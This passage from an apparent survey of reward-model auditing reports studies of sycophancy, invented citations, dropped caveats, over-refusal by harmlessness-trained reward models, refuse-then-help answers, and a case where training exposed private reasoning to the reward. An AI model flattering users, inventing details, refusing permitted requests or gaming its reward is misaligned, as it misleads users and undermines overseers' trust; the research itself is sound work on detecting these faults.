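| Skywork 0.6B (Qwen) | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork 8B (Qwen) | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Allen Institute 8B (Llama) | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork 8B (Llama), the leader | 30.8% | 89.3% |

Even the best of the five reward models dropped a correct ranking in response to almost a quarter of wrong suggestions. The leader of RewardBench 2 did so for nearly a third. The Allen Institute's model did so almost twice as often as the leader, although both are built on Llama 3.1. The two larger Skywork models use the same training recipe on different language models, and their rates are much closer to each other. This suggests that preference training matters more here than the underlying language model, but the evidence is thin because it comes from only three reward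 models of this size.

The right-hand column shows that not every change in ranking is agreement with the user. The OpenAssistant model had ranked the correct answer first on all these questions, yet it ranked another answer first 40% of the time when the user endorsed the correct one. Its rankings are probably unstable. With four options, a reward model that scored at random would pass the filter on a quarter of the questions, and any change to the prompt could then change the order. The OpenAssistant model's 63.3% therefore overstates its sycophancy. The leader also stopped ranking the correct answer first in about 11% of cases where the user had endorsed it, so some instability may affect its figures too.

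Results also varied with the subject. The leading model favoured the user's wrong answer on 51% of the school mathematics questions but on only 12% of those in PlausibleQA. The one-line mathematics answers show no working, so a reward model would have to solve the problem internally to rank them confidently. It may often have passed the filter by a margin so small that any opinion could outweigh it. The leading model did not always follow the user, however. On questions it had ranked wrongly, a correct suggestion corrected its ranking in only 27% to 50% of cases.

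These rates count only reversals, so they miss smaller shifts. In the Australian example, the wrong opinion turned Canberra's lead of 0.8 points into a deficit of 0.3. If it had only reduced the lead to 0.1, the test would have recorded no sycophancy. Suppose a policy starts out answering "Sydney" 10% of the time and "Canberra" otherwise, and is trained at β = 0.2. By the amplification formula, it ends up answering "Sydney" 0.2% of the time if Canberra leads by 0.8, 6% if Canberra leads by 0.1, and 33% if Sydney leads by 0.3. A reward model can therefore pass the test on a question and still produce a policy that is far more likely to give the wrong answer when the user suggests it.

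### Flattery without a factual error

Fein and colleagues describe their measure as a simplified model of sycophancy. Most of their study covers questions with checkable answers, but much flattery doesn't involve such questions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* also tests whether chatbots mirror a user's opinions and whether they protect a user's self-image by validating feelings, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a doubtful premise. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews tests that apply pressure over several turns. It also reviews research in which AI systems endorsed people's conduct more often than other people did, even when the conduct was unsafe or unethical, which is much how the GPT-4o update failed.

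Sycophancy is hard to test for because agreement is sometimes right. *FIGS* (2026) therefore tested eight chatbots, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 390 conversations in which the danger is sycophancy and 110 in which it is coldness. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 7.4%. But even in the conversations where sycophancy was the danger, the instruction made most of the chatbots cold more often, and about half of the new failures were severe.

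A reward model could fail in the same way. If it penalized all agreement with the user, it would have a perfect regressive rate, and the fault would show only on questions where the user is right. For open-ended advice, a test would need pairs of responses for which people have already decided whether support or frankness is better.

### Invented sources and missing caveats

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test for deception. Two New York attorneys prepared legal questions with sound answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to contain one fault while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the pairs. The researchers scored the pairs with eight open reward models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. For four of the faults, the table gives the share of pairs in which a reward model scored the sound answer higher.

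| Fault in the other answer | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites invented court cases | 33.9% | 85.5% | 98.4% |
| Bends its reasoning towards the outcome the user wants | 51.4% | 90.0% | 98.6% |
| Omits one part of a legal test | 45.7% | 60.0% | 78.6% |
| Drops caveats such as "likely" or "generally" | 21.4% | 67.1% | 77.1% |

Most of the reward models gave lower scores to answers containing invented cases, but two, including the smallest Skywork model that Fein and colleagues tested, gave those answers higher scores. Size helped little overall, since the largest of the eight models had a lower average than two much smaller ones. Each row is based on only 60 to 70 pairs, so a ten-point difference between two reward models could be due to chance.

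The result for caveats supports the finding about hedges and is in one way stronger, because the answers needed these caveats. A stock phrase in front of a one-line answer may add nothing, but a lawyer who left out these caveats would be overstating the case. The worst reward model scored the overstated version higher in almost four pairs out of five.

The figures for invented cases are harder to interpret. In Liu and colleagues' printed example, a tenant with a mouldy flat asks about defences, remedies and procedural steps. The sound answer lists the steps, such as filing a response in time and attending the hearing, while the faulty one adds a fictitious case and omits most of the steps. A reward model could prefer the sound answer because it is more complete, without detecting the invention. These pairs also test only whether an answer is false or overstated. They do not test whether a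 model is deceptive in the stricter sense of saying what it has reason to believe is untrue, because that depends on facts about the model that the answer's text does not contain.

### Harmful answers

Tests for harmful content are more common. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested five reward models that rank highly on the first RewardBench, using 1,183 prompts, each with one safe and one unsafe answer. The models gave the safe answer the higher score in 84.0% to 92.2% of pairs. Four of the five did worst on discrimination, at 76% to 86%, but reached at least 90% on dangerous information.

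The same study found signs of a similar weakness in a more controlled test, which compared sentences that continue a short text with a stereotype or with its opposite. All five reward models scored the stereotype higher in most pairs about gender (52% to 67%), while four of the five scored the opposite higher in most pairs about race. These tendencies nearly cancelled out in the overall average, so a single bias score would have made most of the reward models look neutral.

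A reward model can also score well on harmlessness by rewarding refusals whether or not the prompt calls for one. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained small reward models on only the harmlessness half of Anthropic's comparisons. On one safety test, these models made the right choice for 98.7% of the prompts that called for a refusal but only 5.8% of those that deserved an answer. A test with only the first kind of prompt would not have revealed this fault.

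The same reward models did surprisingly well on pairs where a fluent answer addresses a slightly different question from the one asked. They chose the plainer, correct answer 74% of the time, compared with 23% for reward models trained only on helpfulness. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as a sign that harmlessness training protects against deceptive answers. However, on one set of ordinary comparisons, the harmlessness models picked the better answer only 16% of the time. A reward model that tends to favour the answer that looks less helpful would produce both results. It would do well on the first test only because the more attractive answer in each pair is the wrong one.

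The wording of the prompt can affect a test's result as much as the content of the answers. Ghazaryan and Dönmez had their reward models compare short descriptions of morally acceptable and unacceptable actions. With a standard question as the prompt, a reward model with 70 billion parameters preferred the acceptable action in 39% of pairs. When the prompt stated what was wanted, the figure rose to 99.6%. A poor result may therefore reflect how the researchers posed the task, and repeating the test with several prompts is an easy way to check.

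Each of these tests also began with someone suspecting a particular fault. The signal that led ChatGPT to mention goblins could have passed them all, because none compares an answer that mentions a goblin with one that does not.

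## Searches for faults that nobody had listed

Fein and colleagues knew to test for length bias and sycophancy, but researchers looking for unsuspected faults first need ideas about what to measure. A language model can suggest properties to test by reading a batch of scored answers and describing what the high-scoring ones share. Counterfactual pairs then show whether a suspected property raises the score. This method requires only submitting answers and reading scores, so it works even when nobody understands the reward model's internals.

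### An evolutionary search

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, turned this idea into an algorithm that keeps its most promising guesses and varies them. For any property A that a sentence can describe, they make counterfactual pairs and calculate two bias strengths, one for the reward model and one for an LLM judge:

R(A) = average of (score of the version with A − score of the version without A)

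J(A) = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with A, counting a tie as half

A property counts as a bias if the reward model rewards it (R(A) is above 0) but the judge does not favor it (J(A) is below 0.5). Claude Sonnet 4.5 serves as the judge in place of people, whose judgments would cost much more.

The researchers also considered defining R(A) without editing any answers, as the average score of a model's ordinary answers that have the property minus the average score of those that lack it. They rejected this definition because a rare property might hardly ever appear in a sample. This definition would also bring back the confounding that counterfactual pairs are meant to remove.

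The search runs separately on each topic, such as Python debugging or conspiracy theories, with prompts that a language model wrote:

1. Six open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores their answers.
2. A language model reads several scored answers to the same prompt and guesses which properties go with high scores. After merging similar guesses, the algorithm starts with about 64 candidates.
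3. Another language model, the rewriter, adds each property to existing answers with as few other changes as possible. The reward model and the judge then compare the versions.
4. The algorithm drops weak candidates and keeps about 16 for which few or no others do better on both measures.
5. A language model proposes four variations of each survivor, and steps 3 and 4 repeat on new prompts. There are five rounds of testing in all.

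In step 2, the researchers reversed the scores before showing them to the language model, so that the best-rewarded answers looked like the worst. This encouraged it to describe what was wrong with those answers. They also didn't tell it that the scores came from a reward model, since it might then have listed biases described in its training data.

The researchers put up to ten candidates per topic through a stricter test, with new prompts and rewriters from three companies. They then removed duplicates, kept only the properties they considered undesirable, and tested those again on prompts the search had never used.

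Researchers searched by topic because a reward model may favor a feature in answers to only one kind of request. The model they examined scored how-to guides 2.30 points higher when they used a list, but the difference was 0.02 points across a broad mix of prompts.

### Faults in a leading reward model

The search targeted the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that leads RewardBench 2 and produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. Ten of the candidates were statistically significant on the final prompts for both the reward model and the judge, with at least two of the three rewriters. The table shows five of these, with the range across rewriters.

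| Topic | Property added to the answer | Change in score | Judge preferred the edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions on politics | Triple spaces between words | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
| Made-up events | A quotation from a named official or agency, with no citation | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8% to 18% |
| The chatbot's consciousness | A claim to learn continuously from interactions | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11% to 12% |
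| Help with unethical behaviour | Common mistakes that get people caught | +0.12 to +1.87 | 21% to 57% |
| Conspiracy theories | Advice to see a mental health professional if the topic causes distress | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17% to 26% |

Several of these are failures of honesty or harmlessness. In one pair, a user asks whether a newspaper published a correction. The original answer says it can't provide this information, and the edited one adds an invented editor-in-chief who denies the story. In another, a user wants to sneak into a sold-out concert. Both versions refuse, but the edited one then lists the mistakes that get people discovered, such as nervous behaviour. A policy trained on such scores could learn to refuse a request and then help with it anyway.

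The quotations led Wang and colleagues to test a broader category, specific invented details of any kind about the fictitious event. Adding them raised the reward model's score by 2.52 points on average, although the judge preferred the edited version only 15.6% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2.52 implies that 93% of raters would prefer the version with invented details. The search had therefore found a special case of a larger fault, which a person had to recognise. Wang and colleagues suggest that rewards like this may help explain why chatbots in the experiments by Wen and colleagues became more convincing without becoming more accurate.

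The triple spaces are an example of what repeated variation can add to a search. One of the sampled answers contained a typing error, so the language model generated the hypothesis that the reward model gave higher scores to answers with spelling mistakes.

| Round | Property | Change in score | Judge preferred the edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
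| First variation | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Second variation | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Third variation | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two ideas were wrong. None of the sampled answers contained triple spaces, so studying the samples alone would not have revealed this preference. Wang and colleagues also compared deep and shallow searches that each tried 320 candidates per topic. Five rounds of testing gave better results than three, and three better than one, but they ran each version only once.

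The preference for triple spaces also varies with the topic. When Wang and colleagues measured it on all 20 topics, the change in score ranged from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails and was negative for seven topics. A developer who tested only emails, code and mathematics would have concluded that the reward model penalises odd spacing.

### Whose judgment makes it a fault

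The results of such a search depend on the judge's values. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reward model both overrate a confident tone, J(A) will be above 0.5 and the algorithm will not count confidence as a bias. The judge may also mark down something that many people would accept. For example, some readers might find advice to see a professional "if this is causing you distress" condescending, while others might find it kind. The researchers check the list themselves and remove some doubtful cases, but this replaces the judge's values with their own.

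The definition also misses properties that are harmless in one answer but irritating in every answer. Ending a programming answer with "Hope this helps!" raised its score by about 0.9 points. The phrase's win rate with the judge was exactly 50%, so it did not qualify as a bias. But by the amplification formula, a policy that initially uses it in 1% of answers would use it in about half of them at β = 0.2. The definition might have missed the goblins for the same reason. OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, and a judge that compares two answers at a time is shown only one or two.

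### What else an edit changes

Wang and colleagues checked in several ways that their edits changed little besides the intended property. For 16 of the 17 properties, at least 91% of the rewritten answers had the intended property. A language model that was shown pairs without being told the edit described it essentially correctly in 93% of cases. GPT-5 mini also rated over 95% of the edits from each rewriter as nearly minimal, although it was one of the rewriters.

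The score changes produced by any two of the three rewriters had a correlation of only about 0.5, however. For one property, long bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos, the change was 6.37 points with one rewriter but 0.27 and 0.99 with the other two. The first rewriter had probably added something else that raised the score. Without the other two, long bullet points would have looked like the strongest bias on the list, but they failed the significance test for the reward model.

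Using three rewriters does not help if all of them make the same unintended change. Usually, only one answer in each pair had been rewritten, and the unedited answer served as the version without the property. If rewriters also improve the general polish of an answer, that improvement would count in favour of the property. Polish is unlikely to explain the effect of triple spaces, which was similar with all three rewriters and reversed on some topics. Unintended changes are a more serious concern for edits that add a sentence, because the extra sentence may make a bare refusal look more complete.

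### Faults the search may have missed

To measure how often the guessing step would find a real bias, Wang and colleagues planted three in a reward model. They raised its score whenever an answer opened with a word such as "Sure", used section headings or contained a list. The judge was a second copy of the model, in which these properties lowered the score. They also added random noise to both models to represent everything else that affects a score.

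The guessing step could identify the planted property even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. It worked best when substantial shares of the answers had and lacked the property. The exact rates are uncertain because each setting had only ten trials.

Wang and colleagues conclude that they probably have not missed any obvious and widespread bias. The result is weaker evidence about obscure biases. All three planted properties are familiar features of chatbot answers, and the language model named them even when the scores carried almost no information about them, so it may have relied on prior expectations. Finding nothing on 13 topics is therefore weak evidence that the reward model has no faults there. The cost of the judge also limited the study to one family of reward models.

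Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model's own scores to steer a language model, word by word, towards answers that the reward model scores wrongly, such as a harmful answer with a high score. Because the search doesn't start from proposed properties, it doesn't depend on a language model's guesses about what matters. But it yields individual mistakes, and someone still has to work out what they have in common.

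### Rubrics that reproduce a reward model's choices

OpenAI's method, Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), looks for a description of everything a reward model favours, good or bad. Sodhi and colleagues train a language model to write rubrics. An LLM judge that follows a successful rubric makes the same choices as the reward model, so people can read the rubric to learn what the reward model may be rewarding. The objective is to find the rubric that minimises

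average of KL(reward model's probability that answer 1 is better, judge's probability given the rubric)

over many pairs of answers, where KL is the divergence used earlier to measure how far a policy has moved. Suppose the reward model scores the first answer one point higher, which implies a 73% chance that it is preferred. A judge that also gives 73% has a penalty of 0. The penalty is 0.11 if the judge gives 50% and 0.46 if it gives 27%. A rubric therefore loses most when it leads the judge to contradict a clear preference.

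Training repeats four steps. The language model writes candidate rubrics, the judge applies each one to pairs that the reward model has scored, reinforcement learning makes rubrics that better match the reward model more likely, and the results go into the instructions for the next attempt. In one run, early rubrics relied on rules that capped an answer's grade if it had particular flaws. Later rubrics dropped most of these rules and matched the reward model better.

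Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two OpenAI reward models. One had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, the other from experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. These are some of the differences between a top-scoring rubric for each:

| | Ordinary users | Expert raters |
|---|---|---|
| First criterion | Addressing the request directly | Delivering exactly what the user asked for, with few extras |
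| Place of accuracy | Fourth, after concrete deliverables and proactive help | Second |
| Missing information | Penalises caution and refusal to guess | Prefers a short refusal or a targeted question to a guess |
| The user's view | Accepts the premise and confirms the user's perspective | Avoids validation that does not fit the context |
| Unrequested suggestions | Welcome when they seem relevant | Unwelcome when they overshadow the answer |

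The rubric for ordinary users describes concrete deliverables, such as code, lists and names, as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". Sodhi and colleagues warn that a policy trained on this reward model could learn to confidently supply whatever the user asks for, with errors noticeable only on closer reading. They also describe the reward for accepting the user's premise as mild sycophancy and compare it to the GPT-4o failure.

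The two reward models were trained on different prompts and answers, as well as different people's preferences, so the differences between them can't be attributed to expertise alone. Still, the rubric for ordinary users is consistent with the preference against uncertainty found in Anthropic's comparisons and in several open reward models.

Sodhi and colleagues also examined a reward model trained on people's judgments of how web pages look. The raters' rubric put content, layout and typography ahead of whether the page worked. In one example, the model preferred a page with a better layout even though some of its buttons were broken. The model had learned what its raters were judging, so a developer who used it as a general measure of quality would be rewarding broken pages.

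### What the rubric leaves unexplained

On new pairs, the judge with a rubric for ordinary users agreed with the reward model about 76% of the time. Rubrics fitted directly to the users' choices reached only about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out inconsistencies between raters, giving the rubric a clearer pattern to match. They don't report how often the judge would agree with the reward model without a rubric, so it is unclear how much the rubric contributes to the 76%.

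The rubric leaves about 24% of the reward model's choices unexplained. Some of these may be choices between responses with nearly equal scores, where disagreement means little. In others, the judge may have misapplied a correct rubric. The rest could involve properties that the rubric does not mention, and these matter most to an auditor.

A serious fault can account for only a small part of this remainder. Suppose that in 5% of pairs exactly one answer mentions a goblin, and the reward model always scores that answer higher. A rubric that omits goblins would get about half of these pairs wrong, which lowers overall agreement by only 2.5 percentage points. The 24% could contain nine such faults, each affecting different pairs. A policy could learn to exploit all of them, because it generates the answers and can mention a goblin in every one. An auditor would learn more from reading the disagreements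 with the largest score gaps than from the overall agreement, because in those pairs an unlisted property may have outweighed the whole rubric.

Even when a rubric predicts a reward model's preferences, its criteria may not be what the model rewards. ARGO does not edit answers, so confounding can affect its rubrics too. If concrete answers also tend to be confident, a rubric that credits concreteness could match a reward model that rewards confidence. The remedy is to treat each criterion as a guess and test it with counterfactual pairs, as Wang and colleagues do with theirs. Sodhi and colleagues also say it is unclear whether removing an unwanted criterion from a rubric would produce a better policy.

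### Scoring every one-word answer

A search doesn't have to guess which answers to test if there are few enough to test them all. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models each score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary was about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

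The scan exposed a fault that none of the searches above had found. Several reward models gave very low scores to words for groups of people. In one of them, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score of any token, below words for violent extremists. To compare the scores with human views, Christian and colleagues used a website where 12,515 visitors had ranked more than 7,000 people, things and concepts. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked the term 6,591st on average.

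Christian and colleagues suspect that harmlessness training is responsible, because such words appear mostly in offensive answers that raters rejected. A further search of one reward model, over sequences of two or three tokens, supports this. "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring replies to both the question about the greatest thing and one about the worst thing. Low scores on both suggest that the model penalises any mention of the group, since a model that had learned hostility to the group should score its name highly as the worst thing. A policy trained on such scores might avoid the subject even when a user needs an answer about it.

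Most of the reward models also scored common words higher than rare ones as answers to what the worst thing ever is, after controlling for how positive or negative each word is. This may be left over from the underlying language model's training to predict likely words.

The follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), traced other differences to the same source, the language models that the reward models were built on. Across 54 versions of the question, reward models built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", more than those built on Gemma, which favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The original language models already differed in this way before preference training. The difference also appeared when the researchers trained reward models from both families with identical data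 and settings, so an audit of the preference data would miss it.

One-word replies are a poor sample of what chatbots write, and the scan cannot cover much longer ones, because a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows 65 billion two-token replies. A low score for a word on its own does not show how the reward model would score a paragraph that uses the word appropriately. The scan is most useful for finding possible faults, which can then be tested with counterfactual pairs.

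### Explanations tested in both directions

Wang and colleagues' method only tests whether adding a property raises the score. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether removing it lowers the score. A language model, the explainer, is given two answers and which one scored higher, and it generates possible reasons for the difference. For each reason, a rewriter adds the property to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explainer is then trained with the reasons that pass both tests as positive examples and the rest as negative examples.

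After this training, 38% to 48% of the reasons passed both tests, depending on the explainer and the reward model, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's. About a quarter would pass if each edit moved the score up or down at random, so the reasons contain real information, but more than half still fail. A failure may mean that the reason was wrong, that the edit was poor or that the property matters only in certain answers. In 82% to 92% of cases, the reasons also correctly predicted which answer had scored higher, but this is weaker evidence because the explainer knew the result when it wrote them.

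From 50 pairs scored by one 7-billion-parameter reward model, He and colleagues derived six possible faults. They include padding, repeating the user's own details and replacing "you can expect" with "you should expect". Another is adding a precise but unsupported level of confidence, such as "80–90%". A test for a bias against hedging would miss this fault because the statement of uncertainty raises the score.

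To test whether knowing the six faults helps to fix the reward model, He and colleagues added them to rejected answers and trained the model further on the resulting pairs. Its accuracy on a test of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so knowing the faults accounts for only 2.5 of the 8.5 points gained.

### Whether a policy would learn the fault

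A fault in a reward model does no harm if the policy never produces the text that would earn the extra reward, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers the policy gives. If a policy used triple spaces in one answer per million, a run with one answer to each of InstructGPT's 31,000 training prompts would most likely contain none. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that developers should still know about such faults, because it is hard to predict which will emerge during training.

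Other faults on their list can spread without such luck. On questions about consciousness, about 10% of the sampled answers already claimed to learn continuously, which is false of most chatbots. The reward model added about 0.8 points on average for this claim. By the amplification formula at β = 0.2, that would raise its share from 10% to about 85%. A developer can therefore judge which faults are urgent by how common each one already is in the policy's answers and how much it changes the score. Even an uncommon word can spread, though, as the goblin habit shows.

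### Inspection by the laboratories

Laboratories may inspect complete reward models before training policies on them, but none seems to have published such an inspection. Sodhi and colleagues come closest. They recommend making the study of reward models a core part of research, and using learned rubrics to decide whether to collect new data or retrain a reward model before training at a larger scale. They do not say whether OpenAI inspected the two reward models before using them, or whether it now does so routinely.

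OpenAI examined reward scores when it looked for the source of ChatGPT's goblin habit, but only after the model had acquired it. The company says the investigation produced new tools for auditing how its models behave. Auditing a reward model is a different task, because a fault in the reward shows up in behaviour only once a policy has learned it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a review of another part of training, the environments that supply tasks and rewards for reinforcement learning. The company paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks and built an automated monitor for them. It has kept some of them paused until staff can review them by hand. The account does not mention checking which properties a learned reward model favours.

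Simply reading a reward model's inputs can expose mistakes. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* describes an error that exposed the policy's private reasoning to the reward in about 8% of Anthropic's environments, so training could teach the policy to make its reasoning look good. The post argues that reading 100 random samples of the reward model's exact input would probably have caught this, provided the reader knew what to look for. At a rate of 8%, 100 samples would contain about eight examples. Reading the input would not reveal a preference for triple spaces, because that fault lies in how the reward model scores its input.

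## Finding rewarded features with sparse autoencoders

A search that starts from a language model's suggestions misses any property that the language model doesn't suggest. Researchers can avoid this problem by looking inside the reward model. Anything that affects the score must pass through the network's internal state, so they can divide that state into parts and measure how much the score depends on each. They then have to interpret only the parts that affect the score.

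Researchers usually divide the state with a sparse autoencoder. Anthropic's auditors used one on a chatbot, and Movva and colleagues used one on embeddings of answers. Most of the studies below apply one to a reward model's internal activity as it processes an answer.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, a reward model with seven billion parameters represents every token as a list of about 4,000 numbers. Reading these numbers one by one reveals little, because the network represents far more than 4,000 properties and each number contributes to many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite such a list, x, as a much longer list, z, in which almost every entry is zero. It then rebuilds x from z:

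z = σ(W(x − b))

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

W is a table of learned weights, b is a learned list of constants, σ is a function that sets weak entries to zero, and each d is a learned list the same length as x. Training brings the rebuilt list x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping z sparse. To keep z sparse, some designs penalise its total size, and others keep only its K largest entries.

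A feature is one entry of z together with its direction d. The entry measures how active the feature is on a token, and the direction is what the feature adds to the state. Training uses no list of properties, so a flattery feature can appear even if nobody thought to look for flattery, but the features also come without names. As *BiasReducer* (2026) points out, the decomposition alone does not determine which feature represents which property. A person or a language model has to read the texts on which a feature is active and describe what they share.

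If the autoencoder works on the state just before the last layer, a feature's effect on the score is simple to calculate. The last layer computes w · h + b, so feature i adds zᵢ × (w · dᵢ) points. A feature with a strength of 3 and a product w · d of 0.4 adds 1.2 points. Nadaf notes that calculating these products requires no further runs of the reward model once the autoencoder is trained. At earlier layers, the product doesn't account for how later layers process the feature. The autoencoder also never rebuilds the state exactly, so part of the score can't be attributed to any feature.

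### From 32,000 features to a shortlist

Riggs and Brinkmann were the first to state this programme for reward models, in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*. Their reward model was built on GPT-J, an early open language model, and trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They trained autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on six of its layers (2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20), using 125 million tokens of web text and Anthropic's data.

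To find the features that mattered, they scored both answers in roughly 155,000 comparisons and kept the 2,000 with the largest score gaps. The direct way to measure a feature's importance is ablation, which means setting the feature to zero and scoring the answer again. Doing this for 32,000 features takes 32,000 sets of runs, so they first made a shortlist with a cheaper method called attribution patching. It estimates the effect of removing feature i as

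change in score ≈ −zᵢ × slope of the score with respect to zᵢ

One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all the features at once.

The estimate is exact only if the score changes linearly as the feature weakens. Suppose a feature has a strength of 3 and adds 2 points per unit up to a strength of 1, but nothing beyond that. Removing it lowers the score by 2 points, but the estimate is zero because the slope at its current strength is zero. Riggs and Brinkmann reduced this error by averaging the slope over four steps between the feature's current strength and zero. In this example, that gives an estimated loss of 1.5 points.

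They kept the 300 features with the largest estimated effects and ablated them one at a time, which took about a hundredth of the compute needed to ablate all 32,000. For each one, they then looked at the answers whose scores had changed most, guessed what the feature stood for and wrote short prompts to test the guess.

### What the reward model penalised and rewarded

One feature was active on "I don't know". In one comparison, removing it raised the chosen answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected answer's score unchanged, because the feature was not active there. In a custom test where "I don't know" was the intended reply, the reward model scored that reply lower than "Paris is the capital of France" and a "yo mama" joke.

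| Text in the answer | Effect on the score | Result of removing the features found |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Lowered it | The score rose, but part of the penalty remained |
| Repetition of earlier text | Lowered it | With two features removed, three of four test answers scored about the same, but a gap remained on average over more prompts |
| Web addresses | Lowered it | A gap remained even with the five most important features removed |
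| "Thank you. No problem!" | Raised it | The score fell back to that of the plain answer in only two of the test cases |
| "You're right", "I stand corrected" | Raised it | The score fell, but stayed above that of the plain answer |

The last row shows the clearest case of sycophancy. The reward model gave a much higher score to an answer that told the user they were right and the assistant was wrong. The effect also appeared with questions about who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, which mammal is the largest and how many planets the solar system has.

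The rewarded feature for "No problem!" was active only if "Thank you" came first, so a search for "No problem" by itself would have missed it. Adding the whole exchange to a correct answer about the capital of France raised the score, although it gave the user no more information.

Removing the features rarely closed the whole gap. One likely reason is that an autoencoder can split one property across several features. For repetition, Riggs and Brinkmann found a second feature that was active on the punctuation after the repeated text. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.14 with the first feature's, well above the 0.016 or so that is typical of two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions. Web addresses had separate features for "https", the slashes and the ending ".com". The test answers also sometimes differed in other ways. For example, some of the "I don't know" answers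 lacked a full stop, and the reward model scored answers with punctuation higher.

The autoencoders were also worse at the later layers, which are closest to the score. Their features were harder to interpret there, and they rebuilt the model's states less accurately. The method assumes that each state consists of a few active features, and Riggs and Brinkmann suggest that this may not be true of a reward model's later layers.

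Many of the features they found looked like parts of helpfulness, such as staying on topic and using correct grammar, rather than faults. Other features were hard to explain. Some were active on the names of films and famous people, but Riggs could not use them to write higher-scoring answers. He suspects that they actually respond to items in a list.

### Where the penalty for links came from

The commenter nostalgebraist traced two of these penalties to the training data by counting how often a phrase appeared in only one answer of a pair.

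| Phrase | Only in the preferred answer | Only in the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| "https://" | 199 pairs | 940 pairs |
| "I don't know" | 165 pairs | 230 pairs |

A rule that always rejects the answer with the link is right in 83% of the pairs where it applies, a higher rate than most raters agree with each other. If the link were the only clue, the best Bradley-Terry fit would score the answer with the link log(940/199), or about 1.6 points, lower. The raters may have had good reason to reject those answers, since early chatbots often made up web addresses. But the comparisons do not record whether a link is real, and a reward model that cannot distinguish real links from invented ones will penalise both.

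This mistake would barely show up in ordinary accuracy tests. The rule is wrong in 199 pairs, about 0.1% of the data, so getting all of them right would raise a reward model's accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point.

The counts explain the penalty for "I don't know" less well. By the same calculation, the phrase should lower the score by 0.3 points, but removing the feature changed the score by 1.2 in the example above. That example was among those with the largest effects, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The feature may also respond to more than those three words. Movva and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 percentage points in the same data, which corresponds to about 0.6 points of reward.

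nostalgebraist also proposed a useful further test, which is to look at the pairs where the simple rule gives the wrong answer. If the reward model confidently rejects good answers because they contain links, it has learned little more than the rule. It might instead get these pairs right, either because other features outweigh the penalty or because the link feature is less active when a link is appropriate. Either result would mean that the reward model judges links with more care than the custom prompts suggest.

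### Objections to the first results

Several readers objected that the features might reveal more about this reward model than about reward models in general. One found it strange to penalise all web addresses, since language models have memorised many useful ones, and asked whether ChatGPT's reward model would have features as simple as "rhyming is good". Riggs replied that he would be very surprised if it had the same problems, which he blamed on inconsistent data and a small, old language model. The reward model also separated good answers from bad ones poorly. Even on the comparisons it had trained on, it scored chosen answers an average of only 1.36 points higher than rejected ones.

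Later evidence only partly supports this reply. A stronger reward model may well judge links better, but stronger models still have simple faults. Wang and colleagues found, without looking inside the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2, that it gives some answers higher scores when they contain triple spaces. The model also often scores a wrong answer stated plainly above a correct one that begins with a hedge, similar to the penalty for "I don't know".

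nostalgebraist raised a different problem. The custom prompts were short and odd, and the reward model might judge more sensibly on the kind of text it was trained on. Riggs thought this was the likely explanation for "Thank you. No problem!", because as far as he knew the assistant never said both parts in the training data. A policy that stays close to its starting model would rarely write such an answer, so the fault might never matter. The same defence works less well for "You're right". Chatbots already say this often when a user objects, as Sharma and colleagues found.

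The most practical objection was that a sparse autoencoder may be unnecessary, because a developer can read high-scoring answers, notice that they tend to be longer or to contain thanks, and then edit an answer to check. The commenter who raised this said that people at AI laboratories already work this way and have found strong faults, such as a reward for length. Riggs and Brinkmann did not compare the two methods. Riggs also admitted that he had little confidence in his method's main attraction, which was finding unwanted features across a large dataset without a prior idea of what to look for. The method was quick and easy when he already had an idea to test. He could write examples that fit the idea and others that didn't, then look for features that affected only the first group.

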